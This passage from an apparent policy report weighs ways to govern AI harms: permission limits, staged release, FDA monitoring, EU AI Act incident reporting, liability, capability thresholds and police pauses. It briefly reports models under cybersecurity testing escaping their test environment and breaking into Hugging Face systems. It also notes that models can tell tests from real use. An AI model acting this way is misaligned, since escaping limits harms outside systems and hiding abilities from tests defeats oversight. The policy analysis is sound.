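Permissions work in a similar way. The assistant in the Australian gym couldn't have removed anyone from the waiting list if it had only had permission to read it. But a permission is only as strong as the software that enforces it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A physical limit built into a machine, such as a pump's maximum rate, is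 much harder for a model to get around. Anthropic's rules for physical equipment require safety limits that don't depend on the model's output.

Limits also block or delay legitimate actions. A customer with a genuine £450 claim has to wait for a member of staff, and some patients need more of a drug than the pump allows. Someone must still choose the limit, but that doesn't require listing every mistake a model might make, which nobody can do. A hospital, for example, already knows a good deal about safe doses.

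This approach works best for agents and machines. It does little to limit the harm from wrong advice, because that harm depends on what the reader does next. For example, a spending cap would not help the supervisor whose summary leaves out that a child was in the house.

### Releasing a tool in stages

A developer can offer a tool to a few users first and expand only if serious errors stay rare. Suppose one use in 2,000 seriously harms someone, and a full release would bring a million uses a month. A full release would then harm about 500 people in the first month. A release to 1% of users would harm about five, and the chance of at least one case would be over 99%. If the developer heard about those cases, it could stop the release before the other 495 people were harmed.

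If it heard about only one case in ten, its chance of learning of any case that month would be 39%. It might then expand the release because nothing seemed wrong. Staged release therefore depends on good reporting, and it can't reveal harms so rare that the first users are unlikely to experience them. The first users may also differ from later ones. A dosing tool that works well for enthusiastic doctors on an adult ward may fail on a children's ward.

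Separate permissions for different settings make it easier to reverse one step without abandoning the whole release. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, they kept running on city streets.

### Monitoring under the FDA's proposals

In a discussion paper, the US FDA described possible approaches to "risk-proportionate postmarket monitoring" of generative AI devices, meaning closer monitoring for riskier products. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much monitoring each part of the risk grid would require.

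It is also unclear who would do the work. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. The agency is also considering what should happen when a product changes, with options ranging from the manufacturer only documenting the change in its own quality system to needing FDA authorisation first. If the change comes from another company's model, the manufacturer has to find out about it, perhaps through technical controls or a contract with the developer.

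Recall data give some reason for caution about letting this monitoring make up for weaker evidence before sale. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller after the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures.

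### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists what counts:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

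*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The article is due to apply from 2 August 2026. But lawmakers have postponed most duties for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

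The duty to report under Article 73 also depends on how the Act classifies a system's risk. If a patient dies after following advice from a general chatbot that isn't high-risk, the provider doesn't have to report the death under that article. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, but it doesn't cover every company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

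Some harms never appear as a single incident. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting for assuming that one system causes one failure, when several AI systems can interact and cause harm that builds up over time. Recruitment software could have a similar problem. If it wrongly rejects a few people at each of 500 companies, the errors may not look serious to any one company.

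### How much existing reporting systems miss

Hospitals have reported harm to patients for decades, but their records are far from complete. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined cases of harm among patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It found that staff often didn't regard what had happened as harm, or said it wasn't standard practice to record it. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record.

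Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes a sample of 266 events, with answers from 154 hospitals. The hospitals had recorded 94 of the events and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded the other 16%. Rules required them to report 15 of the 94 to outside authorities, but they reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They reported another seven voluntarily. Outside authorities are therefore known to have heard about 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%. Recording has improved since a 2012 report, which found hospitals missing 86% of such events, according to TechTarget.

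Legal duties don't guarantee reports from individual staff either. Swiss health professionals must report serious drug reactions, but studies cited in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* found reports for only 3% to 12% of hospital admissions caused by these reactions. For medical devices, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys from several studies and found that about 45% of health professionals had come across harm or a fault involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one.

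Manufacturers report much more, but often late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. They sent 71% within the 30-day limit and about 14% after it, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months, and 1,004 of them concerned deaths. Delays were most common for class III devices, which regulators consider the most dangerous. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% for class I.

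Reports about AI devices have further gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Over 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices aren't necessarily the worst, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. None of the reports gave the event's location, and 73% didn't show whether a health professional had reported it. The only two deaths reported appear to have been unrelated to the device.

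The reporting form is part of the problem because its only categories are death, injury and malfunction. If a program works as designed but is less accurate for a particular hospital's patients, staff may not consider this a malfunction. Researchers also have trouble finding existing reports because the official device categories have no codes for AI, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains.

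Ren and colleagues searched the American and European databases for reports matching 43 AI devices that makers had recalled, and found none for 22 of them. They searched by device and company name, so they may have missed some reports. But if the figure is roughly right, people discovered about half of these faults without the help of a public report.

An editorial published with the BMJ study recommends active monitoring with data from routine care, so that regulators don't have to wait for reports. For example, a hospital could compare every dose its tool recommends with the patient's later blood tests. This would find errors that nobody had blamed on the tool, but only if they show up in data the hospital already collects.

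### Making someone pay

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares rules set in advance with liability afterwards. An authority can decide which precautions a company must take, or the company can decide for itself and pay if its activity hurts someone. Shavell's comparison depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could afford to pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

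The first consideration favours liability for general-purpose tools, because a hospital knows far more than a regulator about how its staff use a chatbot. A hospital that bears only £4 of the dosing tool's £800 expected loss per use has reason to adopt it for a £5 benefit. Making the hospital pay for all the harm would remove that reason, without anyone having to grade the tool first.

The second and third considerations favour advance rules. If only one victim in 200 makes a successful claim, the hospital's expected loss is £4 again, even though it is liable for the full amount. The gaps in incident reporting suggest that many victims would never learn that a tool had harmed them. And a start-up with £1 million can't pay for £50 million of harm, so liability gives it little reason to prevent the largest losses. Running costs tend to favour liability, because courts deal only with cases where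 someone claims harm, while a regulator must supervise careful companies too. Shavell concluded that using both is often best.

A new EU directive on product liability expressly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

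Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective. A company that excludes medical advice from its chatbot's intended purpose might therefore avoid high-risk status under the AI Act but still have to compensate a patient who relied on the chatbot for medical advice, if that use was foreseeable.

But the directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a ranking tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant would have to rely on other laws. It also doesn't treat information itself as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective.

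Insurance could turn the threat of a future lawsuit into a cost that companies face immediately. If an insurer charged £50,000 more a year to cover a dosing tool without a reviewer, a hospital would have a reason to appoint a reviewer before anyone got hurt. But insurers set prices from past claims, and new uses of AI have few. Some insurers have excluded the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that remove generative AI from general business liability cover.

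An exclusion leaves the business to bear the loss itself. A large hospital group may become more careful as a result, but a small company may go bankrupt after a serious error and leave the victim with nothing.

### Grading the model instead of the use

Some of the worst harms come from unapproved uses. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon won't declare that purpose, and the harm could be so great that waiting to learn from the first case is unacceptable. AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, under which a developer tests whether its model could substantially help with such a task and, if so, strengthens its safeguards.

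Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025. Several companies released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They acted without knowing how likely the harm was, which fits a severity-first approach.

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is simpler to apply, because a developer can estimate how much computation it used without predicting what customers will do. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers.

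The computation used in training is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, such as letting a model do more computation before it answers. Capability tests are more direct, but they have become less reliable because models can more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Most of the companies' commitments also remain voluntary.

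A grade based on use would miss harms like the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that one of the two models involved was unreleased, so it had no customer uses to grade. OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

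The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Thresholds for computation or dangerous abilities are little help in judging the harm from an ordinary mistake in a hiring or medical tool. The Dutch tax authority's risk model contributed to the ruin of families, but it was a simple scoring program that neither kind of threshold would have caught. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't show whether the model adjusts a dose for a patient's failing kidneys. A more capable model may even make fewer dosing errors, in which case the hospital's safest choice would be the model subject to the strictest requirements.

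### Choosing narrow tools

Relins and Birks recommend a tool built for one task whenever it would solve the problem and the necessary data and expertise are available. Its developers have to define a right answer and measure how often the tool gives it, whereas anyone can deploy a general-purpose model without doing either. An organisation that chooses a general-purpose model should record why it needs one.

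They classify a system by the model inside it, so a product that only summarises witness statements counts as general-purpose if it runs on a language model. So does a longer process that uses a language model for one step. They accept that a narrow tool will often be impossible, because the data don't exist or development would cost too much.

A narrow tool can also do great harm, as the Dutch risk model did. But the Dutch data protection authority could identify its use of nationality as discriminatory. Finding the same bias in thousands of paragraphs written by a language model would be much harder.

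The main objection is that a narrow tool may make more mistakes than a general one. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, beat models specially trained for medicine on nine sets of medical questions. General models have improved greatly since then. However, the specialised models were adapted language models, which Relins and Birks would class as general-purpose. Answering exam questions also differs from treating patients.

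For some tasks, simple software may be the better choice. The dosing app in the cardiac arrest trial more than halved the share of badly wrong doses without a language model. A hospital should therefore compare the tools on the specific task. The simpler tool may have the lower expected loss even if it is slightly less accurate, provided its errors are much easier to catch.

### Pausing use in policing

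Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed suitable tests for particular police tasks and published enough results. They argue that testing after adoption would be too late, because by then forces would have spent the money, staff would depend on the tools and politicians would have promised savings.

One proposal is for an independent body to decide when the evidence is good enough. It would publish its methods and findings, and it could require new tests when a model changes or suspend a use that no longer seems safe. According to the proposal, no country has a body with all these features.

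Pausing deployment can also harm people. Relins and Birks expect that general-purpose AI could help police find patterns in large amounts of data and flag complex safeguarding concerns. If a force has 2,000 unread reports and one describes a child in danger, a tool that sorts them badly might still bring up that report sooner than reading them in order would. Nobody has measured how many people a pause would protect and how many it would leave without help.

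Whether a pause is worthwhile depends largely on what people learn during it. Suppose the ward's dosing model is equally likely to save £400 per dose or cost an extra £400, compared with doctors working alone. On average, the hospital would gain nothing by using it for 100,000 doses without checking, or by refusing to use it. If the hospital tried it on the first 5,000 doses, found out which was true and continued only if the model saved money, the average gain would be £19 million. A trial can therefore be worth a lot even when the model is as likely to do harm as good, though the £19 million figure assumes that the trial gives the right answer.

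Relins and Birks also write that each use of a general-purpose model needs its own evidence, gathered under operational conditions. That is difficult if operational use has stopped. Police could gather some of this evidence by running a tool on closed cases, or on current cases without showing officers the results, as the FDA proposes for medical devices. This would reveal many of the tool's errors at little risk to the public. It would not show whether officers notice those errors when they rely on the tool. To learn that, researchers would eventually need a small trial in real cases, with a second officer reading all the evidence in each case.

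A pause would also be hard to enforce. Staff have adopted many of these tools on their own, and some would probably keep using them on personal accounts. A pause that stopped only official projects would leave in use only the versions the force couldn't monitor.
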